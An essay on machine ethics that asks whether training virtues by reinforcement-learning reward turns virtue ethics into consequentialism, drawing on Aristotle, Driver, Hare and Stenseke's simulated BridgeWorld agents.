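# Whether training virtues by reward turns virtue ethics into consequentialism

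## The ideas of virtue, consequence and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving it a number, called a reward, for each thing it tries, so that it comes to do more of whatever brings high numbers. Some researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave well, want to use reinforcement learning to give programs virtues. They hope that rewarding a program often enough for telling the truth, or for standing its ground in danger, would make it honest or brave. Critics reply that such a program has only learned to bring about whatever the numbers measure, and that this belongs to a different moral theory, consequentialism.

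Suppose a used-car dealer has a program that answers customers' questions. During training, the program gains a point for every true answer and loses one for every false answer. After a few million answers, it almost always tells the truth, even when a lie would sell the car. One developer calls the program honest. Another says it has only learned what earns points, and would have lied just as reliably if the points had been reversed. Both agree on how often it tells the truth. They disagree about what honesty requires and how much it matters that the truthfulness came from points, so counting true answers won't settle the question.

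### What Aristotle requires of a virtuous agent

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines virtue as a state of character, distinct from passions such as anger and fear and from the capacity to feel them. We praise or blame people for how they are disposed towards such feelings, such as being angry too violently or too weakly, but we don't praise them simply for feeling anger or being able to feel it. So virtue covers feeling as well as conduct. Aristotle calls someone who abstains from bodily pleasures temperate if they are glad to abstain, and self-indulgent if they resent it.

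Aristotle also holds that people acquire virtues of character by habit, becoming just by doing just acts. He sees a puzzle in this, since a person who does just acts would seem to be just already. He replies first that a man can produce a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody else told him what to write, without being a grammarian. He then says that virtue demands more than a craft does. The product of a craft has its goodness in itself, so a chair is sound whoever made it and for whatever reason, but with a just act we also have to ask about the person who did it. In Book II, chapter 4, he gives three conditions: the agent must know what he is doing, he must choose the act and choose it for its own sake, and he must act from a firm and unchangeable character. He adds that knowledge matters least of these for virtue, while the other two count for everything.

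Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, uses two terms for the distinction these conditions create. A *virtuous action* is the kind of thing a virtuous person would do. *Acting virtuously* is doing such an action as an exercise of one's own virtuous character. A pickpocket who returns a wallet because a policeman is watching has done a virtuous action without acting virtuously.

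Most of the trouble comes from the second condition. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised May 2026) is a person who deals honestly because honesty is the best policy, or for fear of being caught. Such a person doesn't have the virtue of honesty. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it. She also prefers honest friends, isn't amused by stories of clever swindles, and is distressed when people close to her cheat. It would therefore be reckless to call someone honest because they made a series of true statements, without knowing why they made them.

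A virtuous person also needs *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the capacity to see what a situation calls for and why. The encyclopedia illustrates it by comparing a good adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child gets things wrong, perhaps by hiding a painful truth from the person who needs to hear it. Practical wisdom doesn't reduce to a formula. In Aristotle's example, a trainer knows that ten pounds of food is too much for a man and two pounds too little. It doesn't follow that he should order six, which would be too little for Milo, the famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

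### Why a lie is wrong

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which what is right or good to do depends only on the value of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a broader definition, which requires only that moral properties depend on consequences of some kind. That definition would include even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The narrower definition excludes this theory but leaves open which outcomes are valuable. Classical utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, recognise only pleasure as good in itself and only pain as bad. Others add knowledge, friendship, freedom or virtue to the list of goods.

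If the car dealer's program tells a customer that a gearbox is sound when it is about to fail, a classical utilitarian objects because the customer loses money and ends up stranded. If nobody happens to suffer, the classical utilitarian has less reason to object. A consequentialist who values more than happiness can still say the lie is wrong because it produces a false belief, which is bad in itself, but both are objecting to something the lie causes.

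For a virtue ethicist, a lie is wrong because it is dishonest. In *Clockwork Courage*, a defence of virtuous robots, Okamoto (2023) writes that on Aristotle's view the reason against lying is the vicious trait that the lie displays, rather than the pain it leads to or a bad motive, such as treating another person as a mere means. Virtue ethicists still care about results. An honest and sensible person thinks hard about what her words will do to people, and someone who never did so would lack practical wisdom. Virtue ethics and consequentialism will often condemn the same lies, but they disagree on which fact about a lie makes the others matter.

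Many consequentialists accept virtue consequentialism, the view that a trait is a virtue because having it produces good results. On that view, honesty is a virtue because the world goes better with honest people in it, and a car dealer's program that reliably tells the truth may have that virtue as much as anyone does. Virtue ethicists reject this definition. They take virtue to be basic, or at least don't define it by anything more basic, and this distinguishes them from consequentialists more than an interest in character does.

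Okamoto points out that moral theories, including consequentialism, mostly serve to justify actions, and that even a hard-core utilitarian doesn't calculate the sum of happiness before each ordinary act. The reason an act is right can differ from the person's motive for doing it. A mother may comfort her child out of affection, while a utilitarian philosopher explains, correctly or not, that comforting the child is right because it relieves distress.

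### Two ways of being a means

Calling one thing "only a means" to another is ambiguous, because there are two kinds of means. An *instrumental means* brings about an end distinct from itself, while a *constitutive means* is part of what the end consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an everyday example of each. Flicking a switch is an instrumental means to lighting a room, because it causes the light to come on. Playing a certain measure is a constitutive means to playing a sonata, because the measure is part of the sonata. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same end could be reached without the means. A spoken command could light the room just as well as the switch, but a sonata played without one of its measures would be incomplete or a different piece.

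Aristotle's ethics depends on the difference between a means to an end and a part of it. He argues that the final end of human action is *eudaimonia*, his term for living and acting well over a whole life. Translators usually write "happiness" or "flourishing", but it isn't a feeling, and people can be wrong about whether they have it, as they can be wrong about whether they are healthy. He says that we choose the virtues for themselves, since we would want them even if nothing came of them, and also for the sake of *eudaimonia*. Virtue ethicists usually take the second claim to mean that virtuous activity is at least part of what *eudaimonia* consists in, rather than a way to produce a condition that could be described without mentioning virtue. Aristotle thought that a flourishing life also requires some luck, while Plato and the Stoics thought virtue was sufficient.

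Hirji asks how virtuous actions can be ends in themselves when they also aim at results. No one would choose to march into battle if it did nothing for the city's safety, and a generous gift is generous because of the good it does the person who receives it. She answers with the two terms she draws from Book II. The action is for the sake of its result. Acting virtuously, which means exercising one's character in doing the action, is the end, and it is this that forms part of the agent's happiness. The two are inseparable in practice, since a person can only exercise courage by doing something brave. If Hirji is right, choosing an act for its own sake doesn't require indifference to what it achieves, and the brave soldier does want the city to be safe.

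### Learning from reward

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has an *agent*, here the car dealer's program, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent deals with. At each step the environment is in some *state*, for example one in which a customer has asked about a gearbox and the service record shows a fault. The agent takes an *action*, here giving one of the available replies. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number.

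The *reward function* is the rule that sets this number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it over the state, the action and the next state, while *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses only the state and the action. Textbooks and papers use both forms, and the choice affects which rewards a designer can easily express. For example, points for a true answer depend on the action, while points for a customer who drives away satisfied depend on the action's result. In either form, the agent receives the numbers but not the rule that produces them.

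The agent's *policy*, which researchers write as π, is its learned mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. (The proverb about honesty being the best policy uses the word in its older sense.) An untrained policy might give true and false replies about equally often. As rewards come in, the learning procedure adjusts the policy so that it scores better, and what it is trying to make as large as possible is this quantity:

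$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1
$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number the designers choose. The formula adds up the rewards from the first step to the last, shrinking each according to how far in the future it is, and averages the total over all the ways things might go if the agent follows the policy π. With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about a third of a point now. With γ near zero, the agent becomes short-sighted, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, and its choices depend almost entirely on the next reward.

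Changing γ can change which policy earns more reward. Suppose the dealer changes the scheme so that a true answer earns one point and keeps the customer talking, while a lie closes a sale for two points and ends the conversation. Suppose also that a truthful conversation can go on indefinitely. Always telling the truth is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). (Barto, in a handbook chapter also called *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise writes the sum without a last step.) At γ = 0.9, telling the truth is worth ten points, compared with two for lying. At γ = 0.3 it is worth only about 1.4, so lying earns more. The two policies are equal at γ = 0.5. Under this scheme, a designer could turn a truthful program into a lying one by changing only γ.

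The formula ranks policies by their scores. It does not describe how a program picks a reply, and programs with quite different inner workings could earn the same score.

### Why machine ethicists turned to virtue

In most early attempts to build ethical machines, programmers either wrote down rules of duty or gave the machine a quantity to maximise. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, objects that these approaches leave out moral character and learning. Virtue ethics seemed to offer both. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, start from Aristotle's remark that the young lack practical wisdom because it concerns particular cases, which people learn only from experience. They point out that machine learning is also improvement through experience. A system that learns from many cases might also cope with situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and adapt as customs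 change. It could also have virtues suited to its job. Stenseke expects a companion robot for the elderly to need different virtues from a self-driving car. Virtue ethics attracts Okamoto because it joins ideals supplied from above with habits learned from below.

Yet hardly anyone built such a machine. Stenseke cites a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues of more than fifty implementations in machine ethics, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics. The few papers that discussed artificial virtuous agents gave no details of how to implement one. A virtue is harder to program than a rule or a utility function, which a programmer can write down. The word "courage" both describes a way of acting and approves of it, and Aristotle gives no formula for when standing firm becomes rashness.

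Reinforcement learning seemed to remove the need to define a virtue before training it, since a programmer can reward courage case by case. Berberich and Diepold noted that the method resembles utilitarianism, since both aim to maximise expected utility. But they thought utilitarianism a poor match because it has no account of learning, and they argued that virtue ethics can accommodate both learning and maximising.

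## The argument that the reward function holds the ethics

Berberich and Diepold thought virtue ethics had room for maximising. Their critics think that once a program maximises reward, not much virtue ethics is left. The critics' argument starts from how a trained program gets its dispositions, and it has four steps:

1. Training strengthens the dispositions that raise reward and weakens those that lower it.
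2. With a different reward function, the program would have ended up with different dispositions.
3. So the reward function settles which dispositions count as good.
4. So a virtue is only a means to whatever the reward function measures, and a theory that treats virtue this way is consequentialist.

The car dealer's program, for instance, would have learned to lie just as reliably if the dealer had reversed the points. Only the scoring rule makes the training favour truth, so anyone who wants to know the program's ethics should read that rule and ignore the talk of honesty.

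The opening premise describes reinforcement learning fairly accurately, although training can also leave habits that never affected the score, such as greeting every customer by name. The claim that a different reward function would have produced different dispositions is true in most cases that matter, though doubling every reward would change nothing because the same policy would still score highest. But the claim isn't enough to support the critics' conclusion, because other changes would also have altered the program's dispositions. When a lie closed a sale for two points, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.3 made lying the better policy, yet nobody concludes that the discount factor holds the ethics.

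The argument is weakest where it moves from what training produces to what counts as good. A teacher can use gold stars to teach a child that seven eights are fifty-six, but she could also have used them to teach the child that the answer is fifty-four. The stars explain the child's answer, but they don't make it correct. Likewise, a reward function might explain why a program tells the truth without explaining why telling the truth is good.

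### Three conclusions that need different premises

Someone who says that trained virtue "collapses" into consequentialism could mean any of three things.

The mildest form of collapse is a *collapse of selection*, in which the trait exists in the agent only because it earned reward. The two premises about training nearly prove this by themselves. "Only" is a little strong, since other things also shape a policy, but a designer who trains a program by reward can hardly deny that its traits exist largely because they earned reward. She needn't worry much about this, though. Many honest adults are honest because their parents praised them for owning up, and other parents might have raised them to cheat, but it doesn't follow that these adults are consequentialists.

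A *collapse of justification* is more serious. It means that the trait counts as a virtue only because it serves what the reward measures. Facts about training can't establish this, because they concern what caused the trait. The critic needs a further premise about why the designer chose that reward. Suppose Ines believes honesty is a virtue and rewards true answers because they are honest. She would consider a reward function that favored lies a mistake. Tom starts from customer satisfaction, rewards that, and would call any trait that raises it a virtue. Their programs might behave identically, but Tom's view of virtue is consequentialist and Ines's isn't, because they have different beliefs about what makes a trait a virtue.

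A reward need not measure an outcome, though the step to consequentialism also assumes that it does. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposes that a program's objective should be to strive for excellence in the virtues themselves, and illustrates this with a game in which the program plays an immigration officer with a family. If the designer scores the virtuous act directly, virtue isn't a means to a further result. A critic can answer that a score for virtuous acts is still a quantity to maximise, but by that standard almost any moral theory would be consequentialist.

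The remaining possibility is a *collapse of motive*, in which the agent acts well only to obtain the reward or the rewarded outcome. This would be the most damaging result for anyone who hoped to build an honest machine, since Aristotle requires the agent to choose the act for its own sake. It also needs the most support, because the critic has to show that the trained program represents the reward or the outcome and picks its replies as ways of getting it. None of the argument's four steps addresses this. A child who learned her multiplication tables for gold stars may still be motivated by them as an adult, but showing this would take evidence beyond how she was taught.

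A program's motive for telling the truth can differ from a person's justification for valuing honesty. Ines's program might tell the truth only to earn points, even though her reason for valuing honesty has nothing to do with points. Tom's might tell the truth purely out of habit, without representing customer satisfaction at all, even though satisfaction is Tom's only reason for calling the habit a virtue.

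### A model of admired sellers

Machine ethicists have mostly made this objection to one another. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) raised it about the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defines virtue as loving good states of affairs or hating bad ones. They said his account still had to be distinguished from formal versions of consequentialism, which also start from good and bad states of affairs. Stenseke made much the same complaint about the model they then built.

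The model is based on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that people learn what moral words mean by pointing at admirable individuals. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without knowing chemistry if she knows which substance it refers to. In the same way, she can learn what honesty is by admiring an honest person and studying what that person does.

To write this in formal logic, Govindarajulu and colleagues needed a definition of admiration. Their definition uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of affairs at each time. The total utility *U* of an event at time *t* is then

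$$
U = \sum_{k=t+1}^{H} (G_k - L_k)
$$

Here *G*ₖ is the combined utility, at moment *k*, of the states of affairs that the event brings about, *L*ₖ is that of the states it ends, and *H* is the last moment considered. One agent admires another's action if the action pleases her and she believes that its total utility was above zero. Suppose a seller admits that a gearbox is failing. The admission leaves the buyer well informed, which has a utility of 2 at each moment, and ends the prospect of a sale, which has a utility of 1 at each moment. Over three moments the total is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3, so a pleased observer admires the admission. If the prospect has a utility of 4 instead, the total is 3 × (2 − 4) = −6, and the observer no longer admires the admission.

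Under this definition, an agent who triggers admiration often enough becomes an exemplar for the observer. The observer looks for a type of action that the exemplar performs across several situations, generalises from them, and adopts the pattern as her own trait. A virtuous person is someone whom enough agents treat as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that enough virtuous people share. An exemplar is defined by the number of admired actions, with nothing subtracted for harmful ones, so a seller with enough good deeds would qualify whatever else he had done.

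Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the model on a small marketplace. They told an observing agent in advance that one seller was an exemplar, and the agent watched him describe a new item as new and an old one as old. Their theorem prover derived a form of honesty for the agent, which then described a further item accurately. The whole process took 3.6 seconds.

Stenseke objects that a model which defines an emotion by the utility of consequences seems to rely on consequentialism, and that its agents can only admire excellent consequentialists. He is right about justification, because the model defines a good action as one with positive total utility. The marketplace test supports his objection more than he says. In the formula the prover derived, the observer states a fact when she believes that it holds and that stating it has positive utility. This version of honesty therefore gives her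 no reason to state a truth that would do more harm than good.

The critics' argument applies almost unchanged to the model, even though the model has no reward signal. Different utilities would have led to different exemplars, who would have passed on different traits. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where the utilities should come from.

### Stenseke's reply

Stenseke trains his agents on the outcomes of their actions, so he expected to face the objection himself. In 2021 he described it as the charge that his model is "consequentialism with an extra layer", and noted that it resembled his own criticism of the exemplar model. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), he words the charge as "consequentialism in disguise". Both times he answers that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces its actions.

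This works well as a defence of Stenseke's agents against the charge that their motives become consequentialist. In his simulation, an agent decides whether to rescue someone from drowning by comparing a stored number for courage with the strength of the current. It doesn't estimate what reward the rescue will bring. The reward comes afterwards and slightly raises or lowers the stored number. Stenseke writes that the goal of such an agent is to maximise its reward, but in this design that is better read as a description of how the agent is trained than of what it aims at.

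This reply depends on how simple the agents are, however. A larger network might learn to predict its reward and choose whatever it predicts will score best, in which case the reward would guide its choices directly. Lacking a bad motive also isn't the same as having a good one. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* grants that its immigration officer doesn't understand compassion or food, and adds that it doesn't have to. That may be true for producing compassionate behaviour. But Aristotle's virtuous agent has to know what he is doing and choose it for its own sake, and comparing two numbers doesn't obviously involve choosing for the sake of anything.

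One participant in an online forum discussion about AI agency accepts roughly Stenseke's description but draws the opposite conclusion. On this view, a virtue is the policy that some motivator generates, not a motivator itself, so an agent that runs on virtue alone is an ordinary program carrying out its instructions. This fairly describes many trained systems, but it depends on using "motivator" to mean whatever shaped the policy. Natural selection shaped parental affection because affectionate parents left more descendants, but a mother comforts her child out of affection, not to leave more descendants.

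Stenseke's reply doesn't address the collapse of justification. He borrows from Plato and Aristotle the example of a knife, whose virtues are the qualities that let it cut well. The sharp edge does the cutting, but sharpness is a merit in a knife only because people want things cut. In the same way, character could produce all of an agent's actions and still be good only because of what it brings about.

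Stenseke defines virtue this way. If the designer sets "increase moral good X" as the agent's end, the agent's virtues are the traits that help it increase X. He accepts that a form of consequentialism drives the learning, and that choosing X poses the same challenge consequentialists face when they say what is good. His position corresponds to Tom's, described above.

One of the reward functions in Stenseke's simulation, however, rewards agents for selfishness. He says that those agents become virtuous only in the sense of maximising their selfish behaviour, and he calls the idea of flourishing behind them "rather inappropriate". The agents satisfy their reward function perfectly well, so he is judging it by some other standard, and the third step of the argument fails as a claim about him. He judges the simulated populations by their death rate, which he admits is a crude and utilitarian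 measure. He also suggests having people judge an agent's conduct, which would allow standards other than survival.

### Keeping virtue out of the reward

A designer might try to escape the argument by storing the virtues somewhere other than the reward function. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, put reward design on the consequentialist side of machine ethics. They want virtues to be dispositions of the policy, stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. One technique they recommend is affinity-based reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes down a template of virtuous behaviour, π₀, and training maximises

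$$
J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L
$$

*R* is the ordinary reward, *L* is the average squared difference between the program's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets the weight given to *L*.

Suppose the dealer now gives one point for a lie that closes a sale and nothing for the truth, but the template tells the truth 95% of the time. If *p* is the program's probability of telling the truth, training maximises (1 − *p*) − λ(*p* − 0.95)². The best value of *p* is 0.95 − 1/(2λ), or zero if that is negative. The program always lies when λ is 0.5, tells the truth 45% of the time when λ is 1, and tells the truth 90% of the time when λ is 10. Ghasemi and Crowley report the same pattern in an experiment with a simple role-playing game, where the program learned to take the virtuous action more often as λ rose, moving towards the template's frequency.

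In this set-up the reward does not hold the ethics, since lying increases the reward and any honesty the program has comes from the template. The penalty compares the program's behaviour with the template, regardless of what the behaviour leads to. But the critic can restate the argument about the whole quantity *J*, because a different template would have produced different dispositions, and the designer must still explain why the program should copy this one. If the explanation is that programs like the template make customers better off, the justification is consequentialist.

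Ghasemi and Crowley also suggest giving each virtue its own score, so that a gain in kindness can't cancel a loss in honesty. That would make conflicts between values easier to see. It has less bearing on whether the training is consequentialist, because consequentialists can recognise any number of separate goods. They end by asking whether any of these methods can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number, and say that if none can, the problem may be standard reinforcement learning itself.

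### Traits that do more good than harm

If the justification of trained virtue does collapse into consequentialism, it becomes virtue consequentialism. The philosopher Julia Driver defended a developed version of this view in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), on which a virtue has to produce good consequences systematically. Hartman and Bronson's *Consequentialism and Virtue* explains that the trait must produce more good than not, in the form of what Driver calls social flourishing, but needn't produce the most good possible. The trait is judged by its actual consequences, in both the short and long run, rather than by the expected ones. These consequences are added up across everyone who has the trait, so one person's honesty can be a virtue even if it happens to turn out badly.

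On Driver's account, a virtue doesn't require good intentions or moral knowledge. Huckleberry Finn helps the runaway slave Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in, and Driver counts his sympathy as a virtue. She thinks modesty even requires some ignorance, because a modest person underrates herself. A virtue also doesn't have to produce the right action every time. Hume noticed that people say, half in blame, that someone is "too good", and inferred that the merit of benevolence can't all come from its usefulness. In the chapter *A Consequentialist Theory of Virtue* (2001), Driver offers the simpler explanation that a trait can be useful in general but occasionally fail.

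A trained disposition fits this theory well. Training also strengthens dispositions that earn reward on the whole, even if they sometimes fail and whatever the motive behind them. But Driver judges a trait by the good it actually does in the world, whereas a reward function measures whatever its designer decided to measure, and this difference damages the critics' argument. If Tom's program keeps customers satisfied by flattering them, and flattery leaves them worse off, then the flattery earns reward but is not a virtue on Driver's account. So even a consequentialist should reject the claim that the reward function settles which dispositions are good, because it records at most the designer's opinion about which ones are.

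Driver would also ask whether the program has a character. She restricts virtue to creatures with minds, which rules out eye colour and might rule out the dealer's program. Hartman and Bronson doubt that she has given a good reason for this restriction, since if all moral value lies in outcomes, it seems that any useful feature could count as a virtue. Without the restriction, the honest program easily qualifies, but so might useful objects such as a well-made seat belt.

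### Archangels, proles and machines

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, gave dispositions a different role. He described two imaginary thinkers. The archangel knows everything relevant, favours nobody, and works out which act would have the best results. The prole follows simple dispositions and is, in Hare's words, "totally incapable of critical thinking". *Philosophers*, an online guide to Hare's work, explains that real people need both ways of thinking and aren't very good at the archangel's. They should rely on sound general principles in everyday life, and think like archangels when those principles conflict or, as *Two-level utilitarianism* adds, when a case is so unusual that the principles may not suit it.

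Hare also asked how an archangel would bring up his children. The archangel would give them good dispositions rather than train them to calculate consequences at every turn, since ordinary children lack the time, information and self-control to do it well. A designer who trains a program by reward is in a similar position. She does the utilitarian thinking when she chooses the reward, and the program then acts on the dispositions it acquires in training. This is very close to Stenseke's picture, in which outcomes guide learning and character produces action, except that Hare regarded it as utilitarianism.

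Ghasemi and Crowley sketch a design that would build both of Hare's levels into the machine. A filter first blocks actions that break fixed safety rules. A "context router" then passes the decision either to a virtue policy, which acts from character, or to a utilitarian policy, which optimises outcomes. They hope the router can learn when to switch by optimising for long-term social cooperation. If it does, the machine will act from character when doing so serves cooperation, and only then, which fits Hare's view closely.

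Switching between levels creates difficulties. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday moral rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no ready-made rule at all, so they would have to think critically very often. Another objection is that the arrangement undermines commitment, because a person who knows that her principles are only useful approximations may abandon them when keeping them requires sacrifice. A trained program that never revises its dispositions wouldn't have this second problem, but it would be stuck with its first answer in exactly the unusual cases for which Hare wanted an archangel.

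In 2020 the philosopher Bauer concluded that if a two-level utilitarian machine can do whatever a virtuous machine does, builders may as well make the utilitarian one. Stenseke reports four reasons Bauer gave for this and answers each.

Bauer argues that conditional rules can do what traits do. Stenseke answers that traits are for situations where simple rules don't apply. This answer is more convincing for large networks than for the agents in his own simulation, each of which carries out something very like "if courage exceeds the danger, attempt the rescue". Stenseke himself raises the objection that his model is really rule-based ethics, and replies that a whole network can behave in ways its rule-following parts don't.

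Bauer also thinks builders are better off without the elusive concept of virtue. Stenseke says, correctly, that he has given it a workable definition. But his definition counts any trait that raises the chosen good as a virtue, so Bauer could accept it without giving up his utilitarianism.

Bauer says designers can load widely accepted rules, such as human rights and legal codes, into a utilitarian machine from the start. Stenseke replies that learning is the best way to get a machine to apply such rules sensibly, and that a designer can build agreed values into the reward so long as she can formalise them. If so, the reward function lets virtuous machines match utilitarian ones in this respect.

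Finally, Bauer warns that a machine modelled on human beings will behave no better than human beings typically do. Stenseke agrees that imitation isn't enough and says he gave his agents a goal to pursue for this reason. This answers Bauer's objection but moves Stenseke closer to Bauer's position. Stenseke's answers make a strong case for machines that learn, which a utilitarian can welcome, but give much less support to the claim that what such machines learn is good for a reason a utilitarian would reject. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) criticises both sides of the dispute. It argues that loose analogies between human and artificial thinking cause the problems of both the two-level machine and the virtuous machine it was meant to replace.

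### Whether a collapse would be a loss

A consequentialist would lose nothing, and she would keep more of virtue than one might expect. Suppose a sheriff can calm a murderous mob only by handing over an innocent vagrant, and that doing so would have the best results. A consequentialist has to say that he should hand the man over. Hartman and Bronson point out that Driver can at least explain why this verdict is so disturbing. A sheriff with the relevant virtues wouldn't do it, because a readiness to surrender innocent people to mobs generally does great harm. A consequentialist can therefore still judge character separately from acts, though she judges both by their consequences.

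Many ordinary people might not notice a loss either. Hartman and Bronson cite experiments by Feltz and Cokely (2013), in which people without philosophical training gave more weight to whether a trait produces good than to whether it involves good intentions. These results give Driver some support, although they only show how people use the word "virtue", and that use could be mistaken.

For a virtue ethicist this is a real loss, because honesty stays on the list of virtues but dishonesty no longer explains why a lie is wrong. *Driver's virtues*, an essay in the journal *Utilitas*, observes that Driver's book contains a theory of virtue without being a work of virtue ethics. Virtue also raises problems about commitment for consequentialists. Driver (2001) mentions the partiality involved in being a good friend or parent, and Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism destroys integrity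 by requiring people to give up their deepest convictions whenever that would do more good. A consequentialist can recommend such commitments, as Peter Railton did, but her reason is still the good they do.

The difference would matter most if circumstances changed. Driver says that chastity used to be a virtue because unchaste women faced disaster, and that it stopped being one once contraception and paternity tests had removed most of the danger. She accepts that other traits can stop being virtues in the same way. If car buyers had cheap, reliable tests for every fault, so that a salesman's lies harmed nobody and made the afternoon more pleasant, Tom would have good reason to train the honesty out of his program. On Driver's theory he wouldn't be removing a virtue, but Ines would say that he was.

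## Simulated agents trained on different rewards

Tom rewards the program for satisfying customers, and Ines rewards it for honest answers. Another designer might leave the reward as it is and push the program's choices directly towards a pattern she admires. Machine ethicists have tried versions of all these approaches in small simulated worlds. These worlds are far simpler than a used-car dealership, which makes it easy to see where the designer's own ethical views come in.

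### Rescue and hunger in BridgeWorld

Stenseke calls his simulated world BridgeWorld. A hundred agents live on a central island where nothing grows. Bridges lead to four outer islands. Only one of them has food at a time, and which one can change every four days. Each day every agent crosses to an outer island, collects food if it has chosen the right one, returns and eats. A successful trip yields 1.25 units of energy and a meal uses 1, so in the long run an agent needs to find food on four days out of five. An agent with less than one unit left at mealtime starves. On each outward crossing, an agent also has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent on the same bridge that day pulls it out.

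The agents face three dilemmas. An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask another, which either tells it or sends it to the wrong island. An agent that has fallen into the water calls for help, and the others attempt a rescue or ignore it. A hungry agent begs for food, and its neighbour shares or refuses. Helping brings the helper no immediate benefit, and attempting a rescue can be fatal, but any agent may later need help itself.

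Each agent has three numbers between −1 and +1, for honesty, generosity and courage. Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices, so a courage of −1 stands for cowardice and +1 for recklessness. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above zero and shares food if its generosity is above zero. It attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the stream level, a random number from −1 to +1 that represents the strength of the current.

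Each agent also has a goal and a running score of how well it is meeting that goal. With the selfish goal, the score rises when the agent ignores a drowning or begging neighbour and falls when it helps. With the praise-and-blame goal, the score rises when other agents praise the agent and falls when they blame it. They praise truth-telling, rescuing and sharing. Stenseke also tried a hybrid of selfish and selfless goals. After each response, the program moves the virtue number behind it 0.1 further from zero if the score rose, or 0.1 the other way if the score fell.

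Suppose an agent with a courage of 0.35 hears a call for help when the stream level is 0.2. Because its courage is higher than the stream level, it goes in, and the rescue succeeds. If its goal is praise, the rescue raises its score and its courage rises to 0.45. If its goal is selfish, the rescue lowers its score and its courage falls to 0.25. After one more rescue, the selfish agent's courage would be 0.15, and it would then leave a neighbour to drown at the same stream level. The two agents differ only in their goal, so the designer makes the ethical choice by setting that goal.

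The learning rule works better for honesty and generosity than for courage. An agent with a courage of −0.3 will still attempt a rescue when the stream level is −0.5, and the others will praise it. But because its courage is below zero, the rule as Stenseke words it lowers its courage to −0.4, which makes the agent less brave.

Stenseke describes the learning as guided by outcomes, but neither the selfish goal nor the praise goal measures lives saved. The selfish goal penalizes an agent for helping, whatever the result, and the praise goal measures what others think of the act. This matters because some rescue attempts do more harm than good. A rescue succeeds if a second random number between −1 and +1 is higher than the stream level, and otherwise both agents drown. At a stream level of 0.2 the chance of success is 40%, so an attempt loses 1.2 lives on average, while leaving the fallen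 agent loses one if nobody else goes in. The two losses are equal at a stream level of zero. An agent with a courage of about zero would therefore save the most lives, and a braver one would be reckless in Aristotle's sense, but praise keeps raising courage past that point.

### Which goal kept agents alive

Stenseke compared seven conditions, each with 100 agents that all had the same goal. He ran each condition for 1,000 days and repeated it ten times. In three conditions, agents could also learn from exemplars by copying the virtue numbers of a more successful agent.

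| Goal | Copying exemplars | Mean death rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no learning | No | 2.452 | 0.508 |
| Selfish | No | 3.037 | 0.257 |
| Selfish | Yes | 4.076 | 0.913 |
| Praise and blame | No | 2.218 | 0.042 |
| Praise and blame | Yes | 2.286 | 0.075 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | No | 1.843 | 0.033 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | Yes | 1.803 | 0.026 |

Stenseke's graphs show the number of deaths per day divided by five, and the table appears to use the same scale. If so, the best populations lost about nine agents a day and the worst about twenty.

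Agents trained on praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. The gap is 0.234, and results for the untrained agents varied too much for ten runs to firmly establish a difference. Stenseke attributes the praise-trained agents' poor results to self-sacrifice in a harsh environment. The untrained agents also had an advantage that didn't come from reward. When an agent dies, a new one usually replaces it, with virtue numbers averaged from two others, so the most self-sacrificing agents die young and leave fewer successors. In one experiment without learning, average courage ended at −0.45 and average generosity at −0.28. These dispositions arose without a reward function, although a critic could reply that survival played the same role.

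Copying exemplars helped the hybrid agents a little and made the selfish ones much worse. Each day the simulation pairs an agent with another at random, and the agent copies its partner's virtues if they share a goal and the partner has a higher score. In a selfish population, high scorers have refused many calls for help, so copying them spreads refusal. Copying can't correct a bad goal because the goal determines who counts as an exemplar.

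Refusing to rescue can't explain all the extra deaths. About ten agents fall in each day, so even if they all drown, another ten must be starving. The most likely explanation for the starvation is dishonesty. The selfish goal favors neither lying nor telling the truth, but an agent that copies an exemplar also copies how honest it is. If a successful agent happens to be a liar, the whole population could end up sending one another to the wrong islands. That would also explain why results varied most in this condition, since the exemplars would be truthful in some runs.

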